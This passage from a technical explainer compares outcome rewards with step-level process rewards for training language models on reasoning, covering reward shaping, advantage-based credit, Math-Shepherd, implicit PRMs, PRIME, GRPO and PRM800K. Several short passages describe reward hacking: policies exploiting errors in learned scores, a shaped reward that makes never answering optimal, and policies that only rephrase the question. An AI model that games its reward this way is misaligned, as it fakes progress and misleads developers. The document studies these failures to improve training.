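Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it, although this works for fixed data. In their example, the first step always gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for option A and 0.19 for option B. A wrong reward model assigns 0 to the first step, 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. The correct and wrong models both predict a total of 0.39 for B, so trying B can never reveal the error. A learner that starts with the wrong model keeps choosing B and getting the predicted total, so it never tries A, which would have given a total of 0.40. The loss is only 0.01 per attempt, but more attempts never remove it. This failure occurs only if the fitting procedure chooses the wrong model when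 both fit equally well. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids it by choosing rewards and values together, which keeps the more promising explanation until the data refute it.

### Step bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A developer who has step scores may want to add them to the outcome reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. (If later rewards count for less by a factor γ per step, the bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).) Over three steps the bonuses add up to

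(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

All answers to a question start from the same prompt, so they share Φ₀. If every finished answer has a potential of 0, each answer's total reward changes by −Φ₀, so the best policy stays the same. In the following example, the prompt has a potential of 0.25, and the outcome reward at the last step is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
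|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer: potential after the step | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | |
| Right answer: bonus | +0.15 | +0.30 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| Right answer: bonus plus outcome | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.75 |
| Wrong answer: potential after the step | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | |
| Wrong answer: bonus | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| Wrong answer: bonus plus outcome | +0.25 | +0.10 | −0.60 | −0.25 |

The right answer's total reward is still exactly 1 higher than the wrong one's. The wrong answer has the higher potential after step 1, but the last step's reward cancels the excess. The guarantee therefore holds even if the potentials are poor guesses, as long as all finished answers have the same potential.

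Now suppose the developer wants the model to check its work and adds a reward of 0.6 for every step that verifies something. A response with two calculation steps followed by a check gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. A response with three steps that check the question and no calculation gets 0 + 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the best policy under this reward is now one that never answers.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, describes a similar failure with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. Riding forward and back then gives a net reward of 1, and the rider can repeat this forever. With potentials, the backward move loses the 3, so the round trip gives −2. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated rider with such a bonus went round in circles near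 its starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus of another form can make a worse policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the problem. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve a given task's best policies.

Safe bonuses add no information about which answers are best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that learn a value for each action, these bonuses have the same effect as changing the initial values. In a policy gradient that credits each step with all later rewards, the bonuses from a state s onwards add up to −Φ(s), so they act only as a baseline. By reducing noise, they can still greatly reduce the training needed.

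### Why any policy's advantages can serve as step rewards

Potentials also explain the second main result of Jia and colleagues: the advantage function of any policy μ can serve as an optimal process reward model. Let V(s) be the average reward that μ would collect from s onwards. If an action earns r and leads to s′, its advantage under μ is

A = r + V(s′) − V(s)

This is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, with V as the potential. Over a whole answer, the advantages add up to R − V(start). A policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes R, whether μ is good or bad. The same holds on average when actions have random results.

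So, in principle, anyone who can restart μ from the middle of an answer and check the outcomes can turn outcome labels into step rewards with the right optimum. But having the right optimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it quickly. If μ fails from every partial answer, V is 0 throughout and the advantages are the same as the original sparse reward.

Scoring a step by its Q-value, r + V(s′), instead of its advantage can train the wrong policy. Jia and colleagues show this with a two-step example. The first step leads either to room b, where the options give a reward of 1 or 0, or to room c, where they give ⅔ or ½. The reference policy μ goes to b and always takes the worse option in either room, so the first step has a Q-value of 0 for b and ½ for c. Adding the best second-step reward gives 0 + 1 = 1 for b and ½ + ⅔ = 7/6 for c. A policy trained on Q-values therefore goes to c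 and gets ⅔ when it could have had 1, because the sum counts some of the reward in c twice. The advantages add up to the correct totals, 1 for b and ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ for c.

### Which results fit text?

For a language model that reasons on its own, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Each token leads to exactly one next state, so transitions are deterministic. They aren't for an agent that searches the web, because it can't know what the search will return. Potential-based shaping and the advantage result hold for any transitions, so they apply here too. Chen and colleagues have a simpler algorithm for deterministic problems, which needs no separate reward model because differences between values already give the rewards, though its bound has one more factor of H. Their hidden-arrow problem is also deterministic, so determinism alone does not solve the problem with outcome labels.

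The equivalence for fixed data still holds for text, but it guarantees much less. It relied on many beginnings leading to the same state. In text, each state includes everything written so far, so only one beginning leads to it. Covering each step therefore requires covering whole answers, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge for token-level training on preferences. Suppose a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.99. It writes that exact solution about once in 23,000 attempts, so for a policy that always writes it, C is about 23,000, rather than the 1/0.99 for a single token. The theorem might guarantee more if a state were a summary such as "72 rolls sold", however the model had worded the calculation, but the summary would have to contain everything that matters for the rest of the answer.

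### Finite compute, learned scores and missing answers

These theorems address how many examples training needs, not how much computation. Chen and colleagues' main algorithm has to solve an optimization problem that they call computationally inefficient, and GRPO doesn't solve anything similar. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between outcome and process labels in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than the information in the labels. That is a reasonable reading under good coverage, but it is little help to a developer who only has enough compute to run the algorithm with the gap.

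The theorems also assume that the labels are true rewards, perhaps with random noise, while most step scores come from a trained model. The advantage result allows for errors in the scores, but it measures them as an average over a fixed set of situations. Suppose a score is too high by 1 in one situation out of 10,000 and exact everywhere else. The mean squared error is then 0.0001. Training can move the policy into that one situation, which makes the coverage ratio 10,000, and the bound then allows an error of √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1 at every step. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out reward hacking, because its guarantee weakens as the policy leaves the region where the scores are accurate.

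Poor coverage is most serious when the base model almost never reaches a right answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that an algorithm with only a base model and outcome rewards must, in the worst case, check a number of answers proportional to the whole-answer coverage. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model that chooses among k tokens at each of N positions. If the base model produces the right answer with probability α, outcome training needs on the order of 1/α reward checks, which is k^N when the model does no better than random guessing. With correct step rewards, the learner can try tokens at the first position until one passes and then move to the second, so the number of checks grows only as N·k. For a four-digit code, that is 40 checks instead of 10,000.

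They call this a computational barrier, to distinguish it from the statistical question that Jia and colleagues answered. In their experiment, answers that started with near-zero probability stayed at zero under outcome training, while step rewards raised their probability. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500. Further training had raised the probability of a correct answer on many problems, but both versions failed completely on the hardest ones.

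The advantage of step rewards in this model depends on a very strong checker. Each question has exactly one correct sequence of tokens, and the checker approves a partial answer only if it matches the beginning of that sequence. Such a checker in effect reveals a worked solution one token at a time. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu note that their combination of pre-training and step rewards does not outperform well-tuned supervised training on the same number of worked solutions.

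## Can step-level credit be computed from good/bad labels on whole answers?

Any policy's advantages can serve as step rewards, so a developer who can only check final answers can, in principle, still score each step. The developer stops an answer partway and has a policy finish it several times. The fraction of finished answers that are correct estimates the value of the partial answer, and the step credits are computed from these values. The estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation, so researchers have also looked for ways to compute step credit from outcome labels without extra sampling.

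### Finishing a partial answer many times

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) trained a PRM on automatic step labels, without human annotators. For example, suppose a policy usually solves the baker problem but has just written the faulty solution with $34 in step 3. After each of the first three steps, we let the policy finish the problem eight times and check whether each attempt reaches the correct profit of $21.

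| Stopped after | Correct finishes | Estimated value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 96 rolls | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Step 2: 72 rolls sold | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Step 3: $34 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 |

Step 2 gets a credit of 0, and step 3 gets 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625. The one success after step 3 came from a continuation that corrected the mistake. The standard error of an estimated value v is √(v(1 − v)/8), which is about 0.15 for the value before step 3 and 0.12 for the value after it. The standard error of the drop is therefore √(0.15² + 0.12²), or about 0.19. The drop is more than three times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

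Eight continuations are enough to find a blunder but too few to rank ordinary steps, because smaller changes are much harder to detect. If five of the eight continuations had succeeded after step 3, the drop would have been 0.125 with a standard error of 0.23. Even when a step changes nothing and the true value stays at 0.75, fewer continuations succeed after it than before it about 39% of the time. A true drop from 0.75 to 0.625 would reach two standard errors only with about 108 continuations at each point.

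Turning the counts into right/wrong labels also makes each label depend on how hard the question is for the policy that finishes it, not just on the quality of the step. If one successful continuation is enough, the $34 step is labeled right. If at least half must succeed, a sound first step on a very hard question is labeled wrong, because the policy rarely answers such questions correctly from any step.

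A PRM trained on many such labels can be more accurate than the individual counts, since some of the noise averages out over similar steps. *Math-Shepherd* reports that step-by-step PPO with its PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the PRM to choose among several sampled answers raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%. But Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, note that automatically labelled PRMs had until then improved on outcome reward models by only 1% to 2%, especially as dense rewards in reinforcement learning. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that labelling steps by sampling also takes about ten times as many rollouts per step as sampling whole answers alone.

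A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between sampling more solutions and more continuations from each one. Setlur and colleagues varied the split and found that a small budget worked best when spread over many solutions, even though this made each count noisier. With a large budget, more continuations per step gave better results.

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, avoid continuations altogether. They train a verifier f to predict the final label y, which is 1 or 0, from every partial answer, by minimizing

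(f(partial answer) − y)²

The mean minimizes average squared error, so f estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. A step counts as an error if it lowers f by more than a set proportion, and every later step is also marked wrong. With a threshold of 50%, the fall from 0.75 to 0.125 in the baker example (83%) would count as an error, but a fall from 0.75 to 0.625 (17%) would not.

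Lu and colleagues tested this on calculation errors, where the two sides of an equation are not equal. At the 50% threshold, the method had a precision of 0.85 (the share of its error flags that are right) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of errors it finds). At 90%, precision rose to 0.94 and recall fell to 0.80. The verifier therefore learned to detect mistakes that nobody had labelled. But a calculator could catch all of these mistakes, so the test is weak evidence about errors of reasoning.

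### Progress under a different policy

Setlur and colleagues propose that a step's reward should measure progress, meaning the change in the probability of success, and that a policy other than the one in training should provide this probability. They call the other policy the prover. With π for the policy in training, μ for the prover and α for a weight, the credit for a step is

V_π(after) + α · [V_μ(after) − V_μ(before)]

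The first term is the usual outcome-based credit, and the bracket is the prover's progress. Using the policy as its own prover gains little. With μ = π, the expression becomes

(1 + α) · V_π(after) − α · V_π(before)

V_π(before) is the same whichever step the policy takes, so it acts only as a baseline. The expected update is therefore the outcome-only update multiplied by 1 + α, which points in the same direction. Sampling extra continuations can still make the update less noisy.

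A very weak prover fails after every step and a very strong one succeeds after every step, so progress measured with either is about zero throughout. For example, a strong prover solves the problem whether the policy has taken a useful step or merely restated the question. The reward also has to be the change in the prover's success probability, because the probability itself is high even after a useless step. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's success probability as the reward, the resulting policies only rephrased the question.

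Their theorem for an idealized update sets two conditions for a good prover. Its progress scores must vary a lot among the steps the policy might take, and they must not conflict too much with the policy's own chances of success. One way to build such a prover is to give the policy K attempts at finishing the answer and keep a correct one if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this "best-of-K" prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how well it separates two possible steps.

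| Policy's success after each of two steps | Gap for the policy itself | Gap for best-of-4 | Gap for best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question: 5% and 15% | 10 points | 29 points | 19 points |
| Easier question: 50% and 70% | 20 points | 5 points | Almost 0 |

On the hard question, allowing four attempts nearly triples the gap between the two steps, but with 32 attempts both steps look good. On the easier question, most of the gap disappears with even four attempts. The best prover therefore depends on how capable the policy already is.

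The experiments fit this pattern. Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict the prover's progress and first used them for search, keeping the most promising of several next steps proposed by the policy. For a 2-billion-parameter policy, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. In reinforcement learning on MATH, progress rewards improved the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter model by 11% and that of a 9-billion-parameter model by 15%. Both gains were more than 7% larger than with outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy in about one-sixth as many iterations. That comparison leaves out the continuations needed to train the progress model.

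The smaller model was the better prover for both policies. The policies overtook both provers within a few updates, but the fixed progress scores kept helping. A prover only has to complete the solution more often after some of the policy's steps than after others, so it doesn't have to be better than the policy, as a teacher for the policy to imitate usually would.

Progress rewards also help with questions the policy almost never solves, because they can reinforce a useful step even when every rollout in the group fails. Setlur and colleagues collected problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model trained with progress rewards solved many more of these problems in 16 or 32 attempts than the model trained only on outcome rewards.

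### Token scores from a ratio of two models

An outcome reward model can also provide token scores without any continuations if it has a particular form. Take two copies of a language model, freeze one as the reference π_ref, and train the other, π_φ, as the scorer. The score of a whole answer y is

r(y) = β · log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y))

where β sets the scale. Training adjusts π_φ until σ(r(y)), with the same S-shaped σ as in KTO, predicts whether the answer is correct. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum over tokens:

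r(y) = Σₜ β · log(π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text))

Each term is the reward for one token. With β = 0.05, if the reference gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the scorer gives it 0.4, the token's reward is 0.05 · log 2, or about +0.035. If the reference gives it 0.4 and the scorer 0.1, the reward is about −0.069. This kind of scorer is called an implicit PRM because it is trained only on outcome labels.

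Splitting a total into terms doesn't by itself put the credit in the right place. What connects these terms to value is that the scorer's probabilities for all possible continuations must add up to 1. It follows that the token rewards up to any point in an answer add up to

β · log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where the average E runs over all the ways π_ref might finish the answer from that point. This is a value, but an optimistic one. If one continuation in ten has a total score of +0.1 and the other nine have −0.1, the ordinary average is −0.08. With β = 0.05, the formula gives about −0.008, so a partial answer that usually fails looks almost neutral. The value also belongs to the reference model, which may finish answers differently from the policy in training. And it is only as good as the scorer's judgement of all those continuations, most of which nobody has sampled or labelled.

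In tests on MATH, *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found that implicit PRMs outperformed the baselines and took much less work to develop. Additional training on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels did not improve them. Those labels also came from checking final answers, so this result doesn't show whether human step labels would have helped.

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, keeps updating an implicit PRM while the policy trains. The policy, the scorer and the reference all start as the same model, so at first every token reward is zero. Each round then goes as follows:

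1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 questions, and a program checks the results.
2. A filter removes questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The scorer gives each token a reward, then trains on the new outcome labels.
4. Each token's advantage combines the token rewards from that point to the end with the checked outcome, each measured against the other answers to the same question.
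5. The policy takes a PPO-style update with these advantages.

The researchers compared training with and without the token rewards under four algorithms. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, and RLOO compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. The figures are average scores on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 updates.

| Algorithm | Outcome rewards only | With PRIME |
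|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

With RLOO, PRIME reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% of the updates. The smaller gains in the table are less certain. More than half of GRPO's improvement comes from its AIME score, which rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30. GRPO's scores fell on two of the other six benchmarks. RLOO's AIME score didn't change, so its larger gain comes from those six.

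PRIME's token rewards add up to r(y), which differs from answer to answer, so they are not safe bonuses in the sense of Ng and colleagues. This means the policy is partly maximizing a learned outcome score. Cui and colleagues rely on continual updates to keep that score accurate. When they froze a separately trained scorer, its accuracy fell as the policy changed, while the scorers they kept updating became more accurate.

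### The step credit already inside GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but rollouts on the same question often begin with the same words. Take the group of eight answers to the baker problem, two of them correct, with a mean reward of 0.25. Imagine that five of the eight open with "12 × 8 = 96" and that only one of these five is correct. The direction ∇ log π for the opening is the same in all five answers, so their advantages add up:

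0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.25 = 5 × (0.20 − 0.25)

The right-hand side is what a PRM would give if it scored the opening at 0.20, the success rate of the answers that share it. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this holds for every shared opening and every later point where answers branch. GRPO with outcome rewards is therefore equivalent to training with a PRM that estimates values by sampling. The proof assumes that each batch is used for a single update and that all tokens have equal weight in the loss.

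This hidden PRM is usually active, but it may cover little of an answer. In a training run with groups of six answers, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had a shared opening. However, a single shared word counts as an opening, and once an answer branches off from the rest, all its remaining tokens get the same credit. The shared part grew sharply during training as the policy settled on one way of writing. The values are also noisy because they come from very few answers. A success rate of 0.20 from five answers has a standard error of about 0.18, more than three times the 0.05 difference that makes the opening's credit negative.

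Sullivan and Koller consider the factor of 5 a flaw. The opening is correct and leads to one of the two right answers, but training lowers its probability five times as strongly as that of an opening that occurs once. If a common opening does slightly better than average, the same factor makes training favor it more strongly, which reduces exploration of alternatives. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share the text up to that point. In the example, this changes the opening's total from −0.25 to −0.05.

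They first tested the fix on a maze with four left-or-right turns. One path had a reward of 1, the paths that started the same way had negative rewards, and all others had 0.7. In one setting, five runs of plain GRPO never took the best path in the last 50 updates, although they had found it early in training. With λ-GRPO, runs took it 75% of the time on average. On mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons and reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many updates. Part of this gain came from avoiding drops in accuracy that plain GRPO caused. In one mathematics setting, plain GRPO lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 51.8% to 48.4%, while λ-GRPO raised it to 55.8%.

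The factor is mathematically correct, however. A policy gradient estimates how the average reward would change, and common openings should count for more because they affect more answers. λ-GRPO divides by the count, which favours rare openings. This increases exploration but makes the gradient estimate less accurate. The tradeoff may be worthwhile, although it doesn't make the credit for any step more accurate.

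### Scores that agree along an answer

Reward models for human preferences usually learn from pairs of finished answers, and training uses only the score at the last token. The scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) used such a model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to score the first half of each answer in a pair. The better answer got the higher score in only 51.1% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

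Nikulkov adds two penalties during training, each summed over the positions in an answer:

(score so far − score of the whole answer)²

(score so far − score one token later)²

The first penalty makes each partial score predict the final one, and the second discourages jumps where a token adds little. In both, the optimizer treats the later score as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise, it could reduce the penalties by pulling the final score towards the noisy partial scores. As in *AutoPSV*, the best prediction under squared error is an average, so each partial score should approach the expected final score.

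With the penalties, the Llama model's accuracy on half-finished answers rose from 51.1% to 84.7%, while its accuracy on whole answers barely changed (92.6% to 92.5%). An implicit PRM trained on the same data reached 79.8% on half-finished answers but only 84.4% on whole ones. In one example, an answer listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8. The new model's score fell sharply at the 10, then partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct.

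The scores are much less reliable for finding errors in difficult reasoning. ProcessBench tests how well a model locates the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. It uses F1, which combines two success rates on a scale from 0 to 100. Nikulkov compared a version trained on mathematics against both an implicit PRM and a PRM trained on step labels.

| Scorer | Labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | Average of four sets |
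|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, 8 billion parameters | Outcome | 72.1 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| Nikulkov's model, 8 billion | Outcome | 68.9 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | Step | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

The step-labelled model is nine times as large, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the step-labelled model's lead over Nikulkov's model grows from 18 points on grade-school problems to 43 on olympiad problems. This could be because fatal errors in hard solutions are rarer and more varied, so final results give the outcome-trained models little evidence about any one kind of error.

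A model that scores partial answers can also replace the second model that PPO uses as a baseline. In Nikulkov's experiments, this cut peak memory by 27% and the time per update by 19%, without reducing or improving the quality of the trained policy.

### Long tasks with many tool calls

Step credit is more useful for agents but also harder to compute. In the 64-turn software-repair runs that Zhang describes, sampling eight continuations after every turn would use about 33 million tokens per run, about 250 times as many as the run itself. Most of the resulting counts would be too noisy to use. If the value rises from 0.25 to 1 over 64 turns, the average turn adds about 0.012, while the standard error of an estimate from eight continuations can be as large as 0.18.

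Sampling continuations also requires returning to the same situation. That is easy for text and feasible with a copy of a code repository, but an agent can't unsend an email. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* argues that neither human labels nor sampling is feasible for agents at scale, because actions can be irreversible, the environment can respond randomly and tasks are long. It proposes a score much like the implicit PRM's, but computed from models the developer already has. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability after reinforcement learning and its probability under the reference model used before training. The paper proves that this score recovers the optimal advantage function, even when the environment responds randomly. Such results generally hold for a policy that has reached the optimum of its training objective, so if outcome training never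 taught the policy that an action was a mistake, the score won't reveal it.

Researchers usually judge dense signals by training a model with them and measuring its performance, which makes it hard to separate the signal's effect from that of the rest of the training set-up. *SignalBench* evaluates 21 dense feedback methods for agents without any training, by comparing their scores with reference values. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same testbed under a new name. The reference values are Q-values from a strong reference policy, and a method is judged only on how well its scores reproduce their ordering of the actions. If three actions have reference values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, scores of 12, 9 and 3 are perfect.

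The methods belong to seven families, including scores based on a model's own confidence, self-distillation and the similarity of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). In more than 1,200 evaluations across four environments and six open-weight models, simple prompting consistently did better than recently published methods, and methods from the same family performed similarly. Both findings held across model sizes, environments and forms of observation.

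These results suggest that some of the published gains came from the training set-up rather than the accuracy of the signal, but they don't settle which signal is best for training. The reference values come from a strong policy, and Setlur and colleagues found that a weaker prover can work better for a particular learner. A method can also rank actions well in a fixed set of situations and fail once training leads the policy into different ones. In addition, a prompted model scores actions directly, using knowledge it already has, rather than computing the scores from outcome labels.

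### Which methods add information?

The label on one answer contains at most one bit, and no formula can identify the wrong step from that bit alone. A method that finds the step must use other information.

Continuations provide information about individual steps through the checker's labels. In the baker example, checking 24 finished answers gave 24 new outcome labels, all about the same solution. Progress rewards use another policy's continuations in the same way, which also adds information about which steps that policy can finish. After training, a progress model can score new answers without further checks, but only by generalizing from the answers it has seen.

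*AutoPSV*, implicit PRMs and Nikulkov's reward model learn from the labels of many other answers and need no new labels for the answer they score. If answers with multiplication errors usually fail, a scorer can learn to give those errors lower scores wherever they occur, and the underlying language model's pre-training helps it recognize them. This adds information that the answer's own label lacks, but all of it comes from the developer's existing data and the model. PRIME also uses the labels from each new batch, which the policy's training needs anyway.

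The hidden PRM in GRPO only redistributes the labels in the group, since it describes an update that GRPO was already making. Spreading the final reward evenly over all tokens doesn't show which tokens were good either, but it can still help. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that this uniform reward made training more stable when answers were long. This is probably because PPO's usual advantage estimate gives less weight to distant rewards. If the weight falls by 5% per token, a reward 100 tokens away counts for only 0.6% of its size, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the second model's predictions. Moving some of the reward closer makes learning easier.

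Faults in the outcome labels carry over to the step-level credit in all of these methods, because the value of a partial answer is the probability that the checker will accept the result. If the answer key for the baker problem wrongly lists $19, the $34 in step 3 will receive positive credit and the correct $36 will be penalized. Sampling more continuations would make the estimate of that credit more precise without correcting it.

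## What do direct judgements of each step add?

Someone who reads step 3 of the baker problem and multiplies 72 by $0.50 can mark the $34 wrong even if the answer key is wrong. A direct judgement can therefore add information that no number of outcome labels contains. How much this helps depends on how reliably the judge recognizes a good step, and on whether training on the judgements produces a better model than training on checked answers.

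### Similar answers, sounder reasoning

Uesato and colleagues ran the first full comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They reported final-answer errors separately from trace errors, in which the model reaches a correct answer through wrong steps.

One version of the model learned from outcomes by writing 96 solutions to each training problem and learning to imitate those that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate human solutions, which the researchers count as process supervision because a written solution covers every step. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer. Their final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% for the outcome-trained version and 22.3% for the other, but their trace error rates differed more, at 19.8% and 11.4%.

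In one test problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he needs for two days. The outcome-trained model gave the correct answer, 12, but wrote in its reasoning that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

Neither version used step scores. To get them, the researchers trained an ORM on final results and a PRM on human step labels, then used each to choose among the 96 solutions. They also used each for reinforcement learning, training the language model to imitate the highest-scoring candidates.

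| Training | How the answer is chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then training on ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then training on PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

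Each reward model greatly reduced both errors, but the PRM, trained on step labels, and the ORM, trained only on final results, worked almost equally well. This is apparently because the ORM had learned to check steps without step labels. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-result labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They also started the PRM from the finished ORM and trained it further on only 1,560 solutions, so the two models were bound to be similar.

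The trace errors are rough estimates because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both annotators marked it, and rises to 31.7% if one annotator's mark is enough.

### 800,000 labels on harder problems

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4 before any reinforcement learning), harder problems (from the MATH data set) and far more labels. People marked each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

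Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question test. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, which meant the PRM had scored at least one step wrongly. In a smaller experiment, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

The PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Five steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.77. If one of the five drops to 0.10, the score falls to 0.08.

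To test the reward models, one fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The PRM's picks were correct 78.2% of the time, more often than the ORM's picks or a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the model's pre-training data, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM's picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

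The large PRM and ORM had trained on different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- the position of the first mistake, according to the large PRM
- whether the large PRM found any mistake at all
- whether the final answer was correct

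Labels that give the position of the mistake worked best at every data size, and final-answer labels were noticeably worse than the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions. The position labels and the whole-solution verdicts come from the same judge and the same solutions, so the gap between them shows the value of knowing where the mistake is.

By a rough calculation, the position of the first mistake can carry much more information than the outcome label on hard problems. If 95% of a model's solutions are wrong, a "wrong" label is expected, so an outcome label carries only about 0.29 bits on average. If the first mistake in a wrong solution is equally likely to be in any of ten steps, its position carries another 3.3 bits.

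Lightman and colleagues explain the difference from the earlier result by scale. In their data too, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. Difficulty probably matters as well. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test built from solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, also gives the share of correct answers that had faulty reasoning:

| Problem set | Correct answers with a wrong step |
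|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

On GSM8K, a correct answer nearly guarantees correct steps, so step labels can add little information beyond the final result. On Omni-MATH, a correct answer is almost no evidence that every step is sound.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* provides evidence about choosing among finished answers. The step labels trained only the reward model, and the researchers deliberately left the answering model unchanged. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), makes it sound like reinforcement learning, because it says the company trained a model to solve problems "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Good results in choosing answers don't guarantee good results in training, because reinforcement learning changes what the model writes.

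### Who labels the steps now?

Few developers can pay for another 800,000 human labels. *SCAN* (2025) describes two substitutes. Labels from sampled continuations require no human annotators but are noisy. Training a smaller PRM on labels from a large language model in effect transfers the large model's ability to find errors to the PRM.

Alibaba's Qwen team compared these sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). PRMs trained on sampled labels did worse than those trained on labels from people or a language model acting as judge. The team attributes this to sampling's dependence on the model that writes the continuations, which can reach a correct answer from a wrong step. The team then filtered 860,000 solutions that had both kinds of automatic label, keeping only those where the judge and the sampling agreed on where the error was. About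 40% remained, so at least one of the two methods must have been wrong on each of the others.

A PRM trained on the remaining 40% did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels. It did only about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, so filtering by agreement with sampling reduced the data needed but didn't improve the results.

The three PRMs performed almost equally well at choosing among finished solutions. This makes the kind of test that Lightman and colleagues used less informative, because PRMs can score similarly on it while differing greatly in how well they find errors. The test counts only final answers, so a PRM can do well by giving higher scores to solutions with correct answers, regardless of how well it judges the steps.

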